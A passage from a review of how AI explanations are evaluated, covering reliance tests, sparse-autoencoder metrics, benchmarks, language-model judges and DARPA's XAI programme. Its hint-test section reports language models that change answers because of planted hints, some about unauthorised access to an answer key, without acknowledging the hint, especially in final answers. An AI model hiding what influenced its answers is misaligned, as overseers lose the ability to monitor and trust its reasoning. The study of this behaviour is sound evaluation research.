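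Loan officers who can predict what the model will do may still use it badly. A reliance test checks for this by having people make real or realistic decisions with advice from an AI that is sometimes wrong, and counting how often they accept or reject the advice when it is right and when it is wrong. In the following invented example, loan officers judge 100 past applications whose outcomes the evaluator knows, and the AI gives correct advice on 80 of them.

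| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Accept correct advice | 60 | 66 |
| Reject correct advice | 20 | 14 |
| Accept wrong advice | 8 | 14 |
| Reject wrong advice | 12 | 6 |
| Agreement with the AI | 68% | 80% |
| Correct decisions | 72% | 72% |

The explanations raise agreement by 12 percentage points, and the officers might well report more trust. But the officers make no more correct decisions than before, because they accept six more pieces of bad advice as well as six more pieces of good advice. Their overreliance, the share of wrong advice they accept, rises from 40% to 70%. An evaluator who reported only agreement would call the explanations a success. Reporting only accuracy would show no effect and hide the change in the kind of mistakes the officers make. That change could be expensive if bad loans cost the bank more than lost customers. In both conditions,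 the officers would have done better by following the AI every time, which would have given them 80 correct decisions.

A reliance test needs enough wrong advice to measure overreliance. If the AI is right 95% of the time, a set of 40 cases will contain about two errors. The evaluator can add more errors, but people may respond differently to an AI that fails often than to one that rarely fails. Jesus and colleagues faced a similar choice when they set the share of fraudulent purchases in their study, as did Amarasinghe and colleagues.

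### Apartment prices and transparent models

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments on whether people use a model better when they can see exactly how it works. The 3,800 online participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with a model's help. The model multiplied either two or eight features, such as floor area, by fixed amounts and added up the results. Some participants saw a clear version that displayed these amounts, and others saw a black box that gave only the prediction. Everyone saw the same apartments, and the two-feature and eight-feature models gave the same rounded predictions for nearly all of them, so differences in behaviour had to come from how the model was presented.

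The first experiment had 1,250 participants, with about 250 in each of the four versions and another 250 who had no model. After ten practice apartments, those with a model guessed what it would predict for each of twelve new ones. They then saw its prediction and gave their own estimate of the price. The researchers calculated three distances:

- simulation error = |model's prediction − participant's guess of that prediction|
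- deviation = |model's prediction − participant's estimate of the price|
- prediction error = |actual price − participant's estimate of the price|

Suppose someone guesses that the model will predict a price of $700,000 for an apartment. The model predicts $900,000, she then estimates that the apartment sold for $850,000, and it sold for $800,000. Her simulation error is $200,000, and her deviation and prediction error are both $50,000.

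As expected, participants were best at predicting the output of the clear model with two features. But they followed it no more closely than the black box with eight features. Following it more closely would have helped, because on ordinary apartments the model alone was more accurate than people using it, who were more accurate than people without a model. The experiment had an 80% chance of detecting a $50,000 difference in how far participants' estimates deviated from the model's, so it probably did not miss a large effect, though it could have missed a small one. Participants also reported slightly more confidence in the clear two-feature model, but their estimates did not reflect that confidence.

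The last two apartments had odd layouts. The model greatly overpriced one of them, an invented apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms, because it added $350,000 for every bathroom. Participants with a clear model could see that figure, yet they stayed closer to the mistaken prediction than participants with a black box did. The same thing happened in a second experiment, in which 750 new participants saw prices divided by ten, so unfamiliarity with New York prices does not explain the result.

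Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues considered two explanations for why the clear version, which showed the model's formula, made people worse at correcting its error. The first was that participants had just written down their guess of the model's prediction. Those who could see the formula guessed the inflated figure more accurately, and that figure may have pulled their own estimates upwards. The second was that the numbers in the formula may have distracted them from the strange layout. In a fourth experiment, 800 people gave estimates without first guessing the model's prediction. The clear version still made them worse at correcting the error, so the guess cannot be the whole cause. When a red message warned participants about the unusual combination of rooms, the researchers found no significant difference between the versions. This fits the second explanation, although such a direct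 hint would probably help whatever the cause.

The third experiment separated people who changed their minds from people who had agreed with the model all along. Its 1,000 participants estimated all the prices before they knew that there would be a model, and could revise their estimates once they saw its predictions. The researchers then calculated a standard measure called weight of advice:

weight of advice = |u₂ − u₁| / |m − u₁|

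Here u₁ is the participant's first estimate, u₂ is the revised one, and m is the model's prediction. If someone starts at $700,000, sees a prediction of $900,000 and moves to $800,000, the weight is 0.5. There was again no significant difference between the clear two-feature model and the black box with eight features. But this time participants with a clear model were no worse at correcting its mistakes, perhaps because they had already studied each apartment for themselves.

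The researchers collected all the first estimates in advance because, in a pilot study, people who used the clear two-feature model had begun to make first estimates close to its predictions before seeing them. These participants had probably learned how much the model added for a bathroom or a square foot. People can apparently learn to make estimates the way a simple model does, which helps when the model is right.

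These results come from one simple model, one kind of decision and lay people. But the explanation was completely faithful, because the displayed formula was a full and correct account of how the model produced its predictions. Participants understood it well enough to predict the model's output and still did not make better decisions. Scoring this study on the Explanation Scorecard also takes a lot of judgement. *Evaluating machine-generated explanations* places the study at Level 1, for listing features, although the clear versions displayed the full formula and seem to fit Level 4 better.

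### When ratings and proxy tasks mislead

*Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) compared a simulatability test with the decision it was meant to stand in for. Participants looked at 24 photographs of meals, each with a question about whether fat made up more than a certain share of the nutrients. A simulated AI answered correctly 75% of the time and gave one of two kinds of explanation: four photographs of meals it classed as similar, or a list of the main ingredients it had recognised. Each participant saw both kinds, in separate halves of the session.

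In the proxy task, 183 people saw the true fat content and predicted what the AI would decide. In the actual task, another 102 people made the decision themselves. Of these, 65 saw the AI's answers with explanations, 19 saw only its answers, and 18 had no AI.

| | Similar meals | List of ingredients |
|---|---|---|
| Proxy task: correct predictions of the AI | 64% | 64% |
| Proxy task: average trust (1 to 5) | 3.55 | 3.40 |
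| Actual task: average trust (1 to 5) | 3.44 | 3.68 |
| Actual task: correct decisions when the AI was right | 78% | 81% |
| Actual task: correct decisions when the AI was wrong | 63% | 48% |

People who predicted the AI's output (the proxy task) trusted the AI more when it showed similar meals, while people who made real decisions (the actual task) trusted it more when it listed ingredients. Preferences differed in the same way, with 62% choosing similar meals in the proxy task and 63% choosing ingredients in the actual task. A designer who relied on the proxy task would therefore have wrongly expected users to prefer similar meals.

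A designer who instead asked people doing the actual task which version they preferred would have chosen the list of ingredients, which left people much worse at catching the AI's errors. Overall decision accuracy did not differ significantly between the two versions, so the evaluator could see the problem only by looking separately at the cases where the AI was wrong, as in the loan example.

Buçinca and colleagues think mental effort explains the reversal. In the proxy task, people had to study the explanation to predict the AI's answer, so they preferred the kind of explanation that was easier to use. In the actual task, they could ignore the explanation and accept the AI's advice. The harder explanation may have encouraged this and made the AI look more competent. The experiments did not test this account directly.

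Scores in the proxy task were also low. Participants knew the true fat content, so they could have scored about 75% by always predicting that the AI would answer correctly, but they scored 64%. Because every participant saw some kind of explanation, the experiment cannot show whether the explanations helped or made people look for errors that were not there.

Explanations did appear to help with the actual decisions. People who saw them made 74% of their decisions correctly, compared with 68% for those who saw only the AI's answers and 46% for those without an AI. This gain is less certain than its reported significance suggests, because only 19 people saw answers alone and the statistical test seems to have treated each person's 24 answers as coming from 24 different people. Even with explanations, people did about as well as the AI would have done alone. The comparison between the two kinds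 of explanation is more reliable, because the same 65 people saw both. The researchers also repeated both experiments and report the same main results.

They then asked 11 people to make the same decisions while thinking aloud. Eight of them preferred the similar meals, as people had in the proxy task. The group was small and consisted mostly of graduate students, but the result raises doubts about using think-alouds to measure mental models. Talking about an explanation may make people study it more carefully than they otherwise would, so the method may change what it is supposed to measure.

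Both sets of experiments suggest that how people encounter an explanation can matter as much as its content. Buçinca and colleagues cite an earlier study in which people made the best decisions when they had to commit to an answer before seeing the AI's. In the apartment experiments, the harm from transparency disappeared when participants gave their own estimates first. An evaluator who tests an explanation in one interface should therefore be careful about recommending it for another.

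### How often researchers run such tests

Suh and colleagues' estimate that 0.7% of papers on explainable AI test their methods on people depends heavily on how they counted. They worked with a librarian for three months to refine two searches of Scopus, a large database of academic papers. The first looked for terms such as "explainable AI" in titles and abstracts and found the 18,254 papers. The second kept only those that also contained a phrase such as "user feedback" or "human evaluation", which left 253. Three people scored each of these. They discarded 16 as off topic and found that 128 of the remaining 237 had tested the method on people in some way.

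The phrases do not include "user study", a very common name for this kind of experiment, so the search could miss even papers that mention one in the abstract. It also left out workshop papers and anything not in English, but the full set includes some papers whose methods were never meant to explain anything to users.

Suh and colleagues respond that even if their search missed nine out of ten human tests, the true share would be only 7%. The Scorecard team found a similar share in its initial search, where 11 of the 165 reports (6.7%) described experiments with people and their results. Suh and colleagues also cite a survey that found some user testing in eight of 25 papers on explaining systems that learn by trial and error. These counts and the earlier estimate of one in five range from under 1% to about a third, depending on which papers the surveyors included, so testing on people does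 not appear to be normal practice.

Counting papers also means counting weak tests. Of the 128 papers, 13 did not report how many people took part, and several relied on two or three experts. Many recruited students to evaluate tools meant for doctors, pilots or security specialists. Some tested the method only by asking participants whether they found it explainable. Buçinca and colleagues' results suggest that these answers reveal little about whether people would catch the AI's mistakes, so the share of papers with useful evidence about decisions must be even smaller.

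### The case for metrics without people

Suh and colleagues compare releasing an untested explanation method to selling a drug without clinical trials. But drug companies also run many laboratory tests before they involve patients, and automatic metrics can similarly test explanations before user studies.

People usually defend these metrics by saying that user studies are slow and expensive. For short online tasks, the expense is modest. The payments listed for the four apartment experiments come to about $7,300 for 3,800 people, although paying researchers to design the experiments and analyse the results must have cost far more. Experts doing realistic work are much harder to recruit, and Buçinca and colleagues accept that requiring such studies for every new method could slow the field down. Large benchmarks also take too long to review by hand, since someone who spent ten seconds on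 each of the 326,790 heatmaps in the LATEC benchmark would need about 900 hours. A developer comparing dozens of settings has little choice but to start with automated metrics.

A stronger defence is that people cannot tell whether an explanation is faithful. Buçinca and colleagues cite an experiment by Lakkaraju and Bastani in which people trusted a biased model almost ten times more when shown misleading explanations than when shown truthful ones that revealed the bias. Scoring explanations by trust would have ranked the misleading ones higher. A reliance test might have avoided this, but only if it included decisions that the bias made worse. An evaluator who does not already suspect the bias may not think to include them.

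Some explanations also have no ordinary users. Suh and colleagues accept that broad human testing is probably unnecessary when scientists use explanations to discover a principle that specialists can check directly. But they reject the objection that people are too biased or too hard to sample. Researchers already test AI models on collections of photographs and film reviews that have the same faults.

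These arguments support running automatic tests first, but not skipping tests with people. A bank could use automatic tests to discard explanations that misreport its model, then try the rest on loan officers, including some cases where the model is known to be wrong. If it started with the officers, it might select the explanation that persuaded them most. It could also end up like the apartment researchers if it skipped the officers, with a perfectly accurate account of the model that made users worse at noticing a serious mistake.

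## Evaluating explanations of language models

A loan officer can read an explanation of a lending decision in a minute or two. Explanations of language models are much harder for people to check, because the models have so many parts and write so much text. Some describe a model's internal parts, while others are reasons the model writes itself. In both cases, evaluators usually have another language model do much of the checking.

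### Splitting a model's activity into features

Each layer of a language model represents each word as a long list of numbers. In Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google that many of these studies use, the list has 2,304 numbers. Describing them one by one doesn't work well, because each number tends to respond to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder is a second, much simpler network that tries to rewrite the list as a sum of more meaningful parts:

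x ≈ z₁·d₁ + z₂·d₂ + … + zₘ·dₘ

Here x is the list, each d is a fixed direction (another list of the same length), and each z is a number measuring how active that direction currently is. The autoencoder's encoder computes the z values, and its decoder stores the directions. Training penalises both errors in the sum and the amount of activity, so almost all z values are 0 for any given word. Researchers call each direction, together with its activity, a feature. These internal features are different from input features such as an applicant's savings.

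In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained autoencoders with 73,728 features for one layer of Gemma-2-2B, with 80 to 320 features active at a time. Training does not label the features, so someone has to work out what each one responds to.

### Scoring a written description

Language models now write most of these labels, and researchers score the labels by testing whether they predict the feature's activity. Korznikov and colleagues did this for 200 randomly chosen features per autoencoder:

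1. They collected up to 15 passages in which the feature was most active.
2. GPT-4o-mini, a language model from OpenAI, read the passages and wrote a short description, such as "math expressions".
3. They picked 100 test passages. The feature was active in 50 of them, at varying strengths, and inactive in the other 50, which they chose at random.
4. A separate copy of GPT-4o-mini read only the description and predicted which of the 100 passages would activate the feature.
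5. The score was the share of correct predictions.

If the second copy gets 46 of the active passages and 44 of the inactive ones right, the description scores 0.90. Guessing would score about 0.50.

A description that is much too broad can do well on this test. Suppose a feature responds only to baseball, but the description says "sport". The predictor will get all 50 active passages right. If 4% of other text mentions a sport, it will wrongly pick about 2 of the 50 inactive passages, for a score of 0.98. But in ordinary text, the feature might be active in only 100 of 100,000 passages. The predictor would pick those 100 and about 4,000 others, so fewer than 3% of its picks would be correct.

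Features can also have gaps that random passages rarely reveal. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) describes one such gap, called feature absorption. An autoencoder that has a feature for pigs can keep its total activity lower if its feature for mammals stays inactive when the text mentions a pig. The description "mammals" is then wrong about pigs, but the test will detect this only if one of the 50 inactive passages mentions a pig.

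Another weakness is that descriptions fit a feature's strongest activity best. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) reported significantly lower scores when the test used only random passages than when it included the most active ones. Researchers still choose test passages differently. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) uses 10 active and 10 inactive examples per neuron, and picks the active ones in proportion to their strength. On this test, a language model designed to use few neurons at once scored 0.866, compared with 0.667 for an ordinary model of the same width. These two scores can be compared because they come from the same test, but comparing 0.866 with Korznikov and colleagues' 0.90 would be a mistake.

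Most importantly, the test checks only whether a description matches when the feature is active. The description of a feature that responds to French text would score just as well if the feature had no effect on whether the model replies in French.

### Random models and half-random autoencoders

Evaluators of heatmaps check whether an explanation changes when they replace a model's weights with random numbers. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) applied the same idea to sparse autoencoders by training them on language models with random weights. In many settings, the description scores were similar to those for trained models.

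A random network still produces different activity for different words, so an autoencoder can find features that respond to particular words or topics. The descriptions of these features may be accurate, but a high average score then reflects patterns in the text and is not evidence that the autoencoder has found anything the model learned.

Korznikov and colleagues kept the trained language model and made parts of the autoencoder random instead. One version had fixed random directions. Another could adjust its directions, but each had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 to its random starting point (1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated). A third had random encoder weights, which largely fixed when each feature would be active.

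| | Fully trained | Directions kept near random | Directions fixed at random | Encoder fixed at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of variation in the activity that the sum explains | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| Average description score | 0.90 | 0.88 | – | About 30% of features above 0.7 |
| Editing facts | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.57–0.62 | 0.63 |

The first row is for one type of autoencoder, and the other two are for another. The editing test, RAVEL, alters features to make the model place Paris in Japan while still giving French as the language spoken in Paris.

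Korznikov and colleagues conclude that their random baselines match trained autoencoders, so current metrics cannot show that an autoencoder has found meaningful features. The table supports a weaker claim, because only the baseline whose directions are kept near their random starting points comes close to the trained autoencoders in every row. That baseline is also less random than its name suggests. A direction with a similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can still have a similarity of 0.6 to one that training pushes it towards, whereas unrelated directions in this model typically have a similarity of about 0.02.

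The description score also depends on when a feature is active. The encoder determines this, and in this version the encoder was trained. When the encoder was random, most features scored below 0.7. So description scores are affected by what the encoder learns, but they provide almost no evidence about whether the decoder's directions are right.

Korznikov and colleagues' test with known answers is harder to dismiss. They built artificial activity from 3,200 known features, some much more common than others, and trained four types of autoencoder on it. All four explained about 71% of the variation, but one recovered 43% of the true features and the other three recovered only 7–9%, mainly the most common ones.

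### What three benchmarks found

Some benchmarks combine description scoring with other tests. Karvonen and colleagues built SAEBench, which has eight metrics, and used it to compare more than 200 autoencoders of seven types. Improvements on the usual measures, which reward accurate reconstruction from few active features, did not reliably lead to improvements on the other tests. Matryoshka autoencoders, which learn features at several levels of detail, did slightly worse on the usual measures but best on five of the eight metrics.

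Two of those five metrics now look unsound. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) audited six of SAEBench's evaluations, including one its developers added later. The two suspect metrics both involve removing a few features and measuring the effect on simple classifiers. One checks whether this removes a planted bias, such as using gender to guess someone's profession. The other checks whether removing one category's features harms only that category's classifier. With 500 features removed, both scores fell as the autoencoder trained, as if an untrained one were better. Chanin was one of SAEBench's developers, so he had little to gain from finding faults in it.

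Chanin also repeated each evaluation five times on the same autoencoder. For description scores, he calculated that two single runs must differ by more than 0.016 to be distinguished from noise, so the gap between 0.90 and 0.88 in the table is probably real. He could not check description scoring against known answers, because his artificial features had no meaning in words.

The metrics were much less useful for comparing similar autoencoders. When Chanin compared very different types, the average correlation between the metrics' rankings was 0.44. For four close variants it was 0.08, so a developer choosing between them could get a very different ranking by changing the metric. The most reliable metric uses 113 datasets to test whether a few features can identify a concept, while its older version uses five.

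In *AxBench*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) compared autoencoders with simpler methods for detecting a concept in text and for steering a model to write about it. They took 500 concepts for each of four layers in two Gemma models from existing descriptions of autoencoder features. A language model then wrote passages with and without each concept, including difficult cases that used a related word in a different sense. The detection score is the chance that a method ranks a passage with the concept above one without it. To test steering, the researchers altered the model's activity and had a language model rate the resulting text from 0 to 2 on each of three criteria: whether it expressed the concept, whether it followed the instruction and whether it was fluent. The steering score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings.

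| Method | Detection | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| Asking a language model in a prompt | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA (retraining a small part of the model) | – | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 (Wu and colleagues' own method) | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference between average activity with and without the concept | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Counting words | 0.914 | – |
| Autoencoder feature with the matching description | 0.695 | 0.165 |
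| Autoencoder feature chosen using labelled passages | 0.917 | 0.157 |

The last two rows show that a feature's description was a poor guide to which passages would activate it. Choosing a feature using labelled passages usually gave much better detection. The better detector was slightly worse at steering, however, so knowing when a feature is active is weak evidence about what it does. Wu and colleagues partly blame the descriptions, which tend to name individual words and miss more abstract ideas.

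In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) dispute part of this result. They labelled features using the tags people put on Stack Exchange posts instead of descriptions from a language model. Steering with these features scored close to LoRA but below prompting. However, they filtered out features that were unlikely to steer well and kept the 50 best matches. Their result therefore shows that some features steer well, but not that a developer will find a good one for a particular concept.

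The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (*MIB*; Mueller, Geiger and Wiegreffe, 2025) tests claims about how a model performs a task. It has four tasks, five models and two tracks. In one track, methods must find the circuit for a task, meaning the components and connections that matter most. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) describes the scoring, which measures the faithfulness of circuits of several sizes and takes the area under the resulting curve, much like the curves for input features. In the other track, methods must find where the model stores an intermediate value. The evaluator changes that value inside the model and checks whether the output changes as expected.

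Mueller and colleagues found that autoencoder features were no better than the model's original neurons at locating such values. The best method was distributed alignment search, which has an advantage over autoencoders because it learns from labelled examples of the value, while they are trained without labels. In the benchmark's shared task, which was open to other teams, entrants improved the circuit results by combining several methods and by filtering out components whose effects were unstable.

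Autoencoders can still be useful despite these results, because they can find features that nobody thought to look for. Most of the better-performing methods in these benchmarks need the researcher to name the concept first. Blind auditing games, in which teams search a model for a planted fault, test this advantage of autoencoders more directly.

### The hint test

A chain of thought is the reasoning that a language model writes out before its answer. Nobody can compare this text word by word with the model's computation, so evaluators introduce one known influence on the answer and check whether the text mentions it.

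Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, ran this test on 12 models with 498 multiple-choice questions. Each model first answered a question without a hint. It then answered again with a hint pointing to a wrong answer, such as a claim that a Stanford professor believes the answer is C. If the model switched to C, Young counted the hint as having influenced it and checked whether the working acknowledged this:

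acknowledgement rate = influenced answers that acknowledge the hint / all influenced answers

For example, if a hint changes 30 of 100 answers to the hinted option and the model acknowledges the hint in its working for 21 of those 30, the acknowledgement rate is 70%.

Chen and colleagues at Anthropic used this test in 2025 and, according to Young, found rates of 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1. Young tested openly available models, most released in late 2025 or early 2026, and found rates from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Model size made little difference to these rates. Young did not test the leading closed models, so the figures may not apply to them.

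The newer numbers may not reflect progress, because DeepSeek-R1 was in both studies and its rate rose from 39% to 74.8%. Young's hints were more explicit, the judge was different, and the company serving the model may have updated it. Any of these could have raised the other models' rates too.

The choice of judge also had a large effect in Young's study. In one method, Claude Sonnet 4 decided whether the working depended on the hint. The other method accepted any working that contained certain phrases, such as "the professor said", and sent the rest to a panel of three language models.

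| Hint | Claude Sonnet 4 | Phrases, then panel |
|---|---|---|
| The model supposedly gave this answer before | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A professor believes this answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| The answer appears in data attached to the question | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| The answer comes from unauthorised access to the answer key | 79.4% | 88.4% |
| All hints | 69.7% | 82.6% |

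The professor hint has the highest acknowledgement rate by one method and the second lowest by the other. The phrase search counts a mention of the professor as an acknowledgement even if the model then presents its answer as the result of its own calculation. The ranking of models also depends on the method, with Qwen3.5-27B first by the phrase search and seventh by Claude. Young compared the two methods with each other but not with human labels, so the study cannot show which is more accurate.

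Readers who see only the final answer are much less likely to learn about the hint. In a rougher check based on keywords, about 87.5% of the workings mentioned the hint, but only 28.6% of the final answers did. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93.0% and 0.0%. Young suggests that models suppress the acknowledgement, though some final answers may be too short to give reasons.

### What the hint test misses

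A high acknowledgement rate shows only that a model usually reports the one cause that was planted. The test would not detect false statements in the rest of the model's stated reasoning. It also cannot show whether the model reports the causes that matter in everyday use, when nobody has inserted a conspicuous sentence about a professor or an answer key.

Hints that point to wrong answers may overstate how often models acknowledge the hints that influence them. Young cites a study of logic puzzles in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged harmful hints 94.6% of the time but helpful ones less than 2% of the time. Young deliberately used only wrong hints. Helpful hints are harder to study because a model that already has the right answer doesn't change it, so the test doesn't count the hint as an influence.

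Some of the cases counted as influenced by a hint may involve no influence, because a model can change its answer when the question changes in any small way. Suppose a hint appears to influence 20% of answers, but 3% of all answers would have moved to the hinted option anyway. Then in 15% of the counted cases, there would be no influence to acknowledge in the working. An evaluator could estimate this share by replacing the hint with an irrelevant sentence of similar length.

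Young cites Baker and colleagues' argument that a chain of thought can help people notice dangerous behaviour even if it does not match the model's computation exactly. The hint test is better at exposing omissions than at measuring how useful a chain of thought is for monitoring.

### Explaining an agent's behaviour

Language models also explain other AI systems. A language model might run several explanation methods on another model and then write up the results for a user. Kim, Mun and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark for these written explanations in *Towards Faithful Agentic XAI*, using Crafter, a computer game about gathering resources and surviving. They trained three AI players, one to seek diamonds, one to hoard items and one to avoid attacking monsters. Each of the 41 scenarios combines a player, a game situation and a question, such as why the player made a pickaxe instead of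 a sword.

The test of faithfulness resembles a simulatability test, with a language model in place of the human participants. The evaluator model reads the explanation and writes five predictions. Each specifies a change to the situation and the action the player should then take if the explanation is right. For example, if the explanation is that the player made a pickaxe to get iron, the evaluator could predict that the player would act differently with no iron there. A program then makes each change, runs the player and records whether the prediction was correct. The score is the share of correct predictions.

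Kim and colleagues also developed FAX, a method that tests the claims in a draft explanation on the player and removes those that fail. They compared it with several alternatives. A language model rates the explanation's informativeness, meaning how much relevant content it contains, from 0 to 1.

| Source of the explanation | Faithfulness | Informativeness |
|---|---|---|
| Raw output of explanation methods | 0.20 | 0.29 |
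| Language model without access to the player | 0.14 | 0.85 |
| Language model with explanation methods | 0.17 | 0.90 |
| The same, after reflecting on its draft | 0.18 | 0.84 |
| FAX | 0.46 | 0.90 |

FAX's score of 0.46 measures the accuracy of the evaluator's predictions, not the share of statements in the explanations that are true. Suppose an explanation makes four statements and three are true. The evaluator might base two of its five predictions on the false statement and get both wrong, then get a third wrong by misjudging how a true statement applies to one of the changed situations. The score would be 0.4, although 75% of the statements are true. Statements that do not lead to a testable prediction have no effect on the score.

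The difficulty of the test also depends on the explanation. One that makes a single obvious claim may lead to five easy predictions, while a fuller account of the player's strategy leads to harder ones. Kim and colleagues therefore report informativeness beside faithfulness, so that an explanation with little content does not look good on faithfulness alone. But the informativeness rating does not measure whether the content is true, and the language model that never had access to the player still scored 0.85.

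Guessing would not score 0.5, because the player has many possible actions. FAX's score of 0.46 is most useful for comparing it with other methods under the same evaluator. Still, anyone who used FAX's explanations as the evaluator did would predict wrongly more often than correctly.

The comparison somewhat favours FAX, because FAX checks its claims by changing the situation and running the player, which is also how the benchmark scores explanations. The version that only reflected on its draft shows that rewriting did not cause the improvement. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that they did not try giving another method the same number of extra runs without aiming them at particular claims.

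### Language models as judges

The main advantage of using a language model as a judge is that it saves work. Scoring 200 features on 100 passages each requires 20,000 predictions, which would take a person about 56 hours at ten seconds each. Young paid $48.99 for Claude Sonnet 4 to judge 10,276 cases, or about half a cent per case.

How much the result can be trusted depends on what the judge does. In description scoring and the Crafter benchmark, the judge makes predictions that are checked against the model's real behaviour. A weak judge will usually make good explanations look worse than they are. When Kim and colleagues used a smaller evaluator model, the faithfulness scores fell, but FAX still came first. In the hint test and AxBench's steering test, the score is the judge's own assessment, so there is no outside check on a judge that overrates fluent text or misunderstands the question.

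A judge that makes predictions can still succeed for the wrong reason. Kim and colleagues also tested explanations of models trained on familiar data about diabetes, credit and reoffending, where guessing would be right half of the time. The language model without access to these models scored 0.74, the highest of all. General knowledge, such as the fact that high glucose goes with diabetes, was enough to predict much of what the models did. When they removed each model's most important input and retrained it, the language model's score dropped to 0.60 according to their results table, or 0.68 according to their text, while FAX's score stayed at about 0.70.

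Another risk arises when the same language model writes and judges an explanation, as GPT-4o-mini does in description scoring. The two copies may interpret a vague phrase the same way when a person would not, which would make the description look clearer than it is. Kim and colleagues also used evaluators from the same family as the model that wrote the explanations, and did not test whether people could make the same predictions.

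Comparing two judges from different companies can reveal a problem, but agreement doesn't prove that either is right. For the hint test, the better check is to have people label a random sample. People cannot tell by reading whether an explanation is faithful, but they can tell whether a text says that it relied on a professor's opinion. The evaluator can then correct the judge's overall rate:

true rate = (measured rate − false alarm rate) / (detection rate − false alarm rate)

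Suppose that in the sample the judge finds 95% of real acknowledgements but also reports an acknowledgement in 30% of the texts that have none. If the judge measures a rate of 62.5%, the true rate is (0.625 − 0.30)/(0.95 − 0.30), or 50%. The error rates may differ between kinds of hint, as Young's results for the professor suggest, so each kind needs its own sample.

If a judge makes predictions from an explanation, an evaluator can swap in the wrong explanation and see whether the score drops. The judge might receive the description of a different feature, or an explanation of the diamond seeker when the program is running the player that avoids fights. If the score hardly changes, the judge is relying on its own knowledge or the test cases are too easy, and the original score is weak evidence of the explanation's quality.

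## The government evaluator in DARPA's explainable AI programme

DARPA structured its explainable AI programme so that the people who built the systems would not also judge them. From 2017 to 2021, eleven teams from universities, companies and research institutes built AI systems that explain their outputs. A twelfth team studied the psychology of explanation, and the US Naval Research Laboratory was the evaluator. DARPA originally wanted the evaluator to compare the systems on shared problems. By the end, the laboratory was grading the design of experiments that the teams ran on their own systems.

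### The plan for a shared test

DARPA's call for proposals, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2016), set out the original plan. DARPA wanted users to understand AI systems, trust them appropriately and manage them effectively, and it chose two areas. In data analytics, a program searches videos, images and records and makes recommendations to an intelligence analyst, who has to decide which ones to pursue. In autonomy, an operator has to decide when to rely on a system that acts by itself, such as a drone. The teams would do the autonomy work in simulation.

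For the first 18 months, each team would demonstrate its system on problems of its own choosing. For the next 30 months, the teams would face common problems from a government evaluator, a role for which nobody could bid. DARPA planned seven steps for this second phase:

1. The evaluator gives the teams a problem, with training data or a simulator, and describes the tasks that might be in the final test with users.
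2. Each team trains an explainable model for those tasks. The evaluator may record how many hours of work this takes.
3. The team connects the model to its explanation interface.
4. People do the tasks with the system, which explains its decisions or actions as they work.
5. The decisions and explanations make the users' performance better or worse.
6. The evaluator measures the model's accuracy and how well the explanations help users understand and manage the system.
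7. The evaluator also tests existing machine learning techniques with a basic interface on the same problem, which gives a baseline.

The problems would vary and become harder, partly to stop teams from building a system around a single problem. Recording the hours would help show whether a team had entered much of the system's knowledge by hand. The evaluator would also supply the test data, participants and ethics approvals, and analyse the results. Under this plan, a team could not choose a weak rival for comparison or leave out an unfavourable measure, as developers can when they run their own studies.

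However, the teams would have some influence over the test. They would help the evaluator define the common problems and the metrics, and the number and type of problems would depend on what the selected teams had proposed. This was sensible for a programme whose methods did not exist yet, but it meant that each team could push for problems that suited its system.

The baseline matters because a new system can differ from an existing one in both its model and its explanations. DARPA assumed that the most accurate models tend to be the hardest to explain, so a team might give up some accuracy to make its model explainable. *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program* (Gunning and Aha, 2019) describes four experimental conditions that help to separate the effect of the model from that of the explanations. Gunning had created the programme, and Aha led the evaluation. The last column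 of the table gives invented results for a group of analysts.

| Condition | What the analysts use | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Control | A leading existing system that does not explain itself | 72% |
| Without explanation | The new system with its explanations switched off | 66% |
| Partial explanation | The new system with heatmaps but no text | 73% |
| With explanation | The new system with heatmaps and text | 74% |

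In this example, the explanations raise accuracy by 8 percentage points, but the analysts do only 2 points better than with the existing system. Most of the gain comes from the heatmaps, so the text may not be worth the time it takes to read. A team that left out the control could truthfully report the 8-point gain and still mislead readers about the system's value.

DARPA also planned three levels of testing, which closely resemble the levels that Doshi-Velez and Kim proposed a year later. Developers would run fully automated checks as often as they liked. Perhaps once a month, they would test explanations on workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Once a year, they would run more intensive studies with more complex tasks.

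The automated level seems to have lost importance early on. The 2016 call does not specify any automated check, and by 2019 Gunning and Aha held that evaluators must judge explanations by how they help people, which requires psychological experiments. One of the six measurements they list is the model's performance. The other five assess explanations and largely follow those from the programme's psychology team, led by Hoffman.

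None of the six directly checks an explanation against the model's behaviour, so the programme mainly tested usefulness. Users rate how accurate they think the explanation is, which measures plausibility. Asking users to predict the system's decisions in new situations gives some indirect evidence of faithfulness, since a false explanation should lead to wrong predictions. But people may also predict well from general knowledge, as the language model did in Kim and colleagues' tests on diabetes and credit data.

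### From common problems to graded studies

The teams' early work suggests why common problems would have been hard to arrange. Three teams worked on both autonomy and data analytics, three only on autonomy and five only on data analytics. Even teams in the same area chose very different problems, as these examples from Gunning and Aha show.

| Team | Early test problem | Form of explanation |
|---|---|---|
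| Charles River Analytics | Detecting pedestrians in pictures | A narrative about what caused the output |
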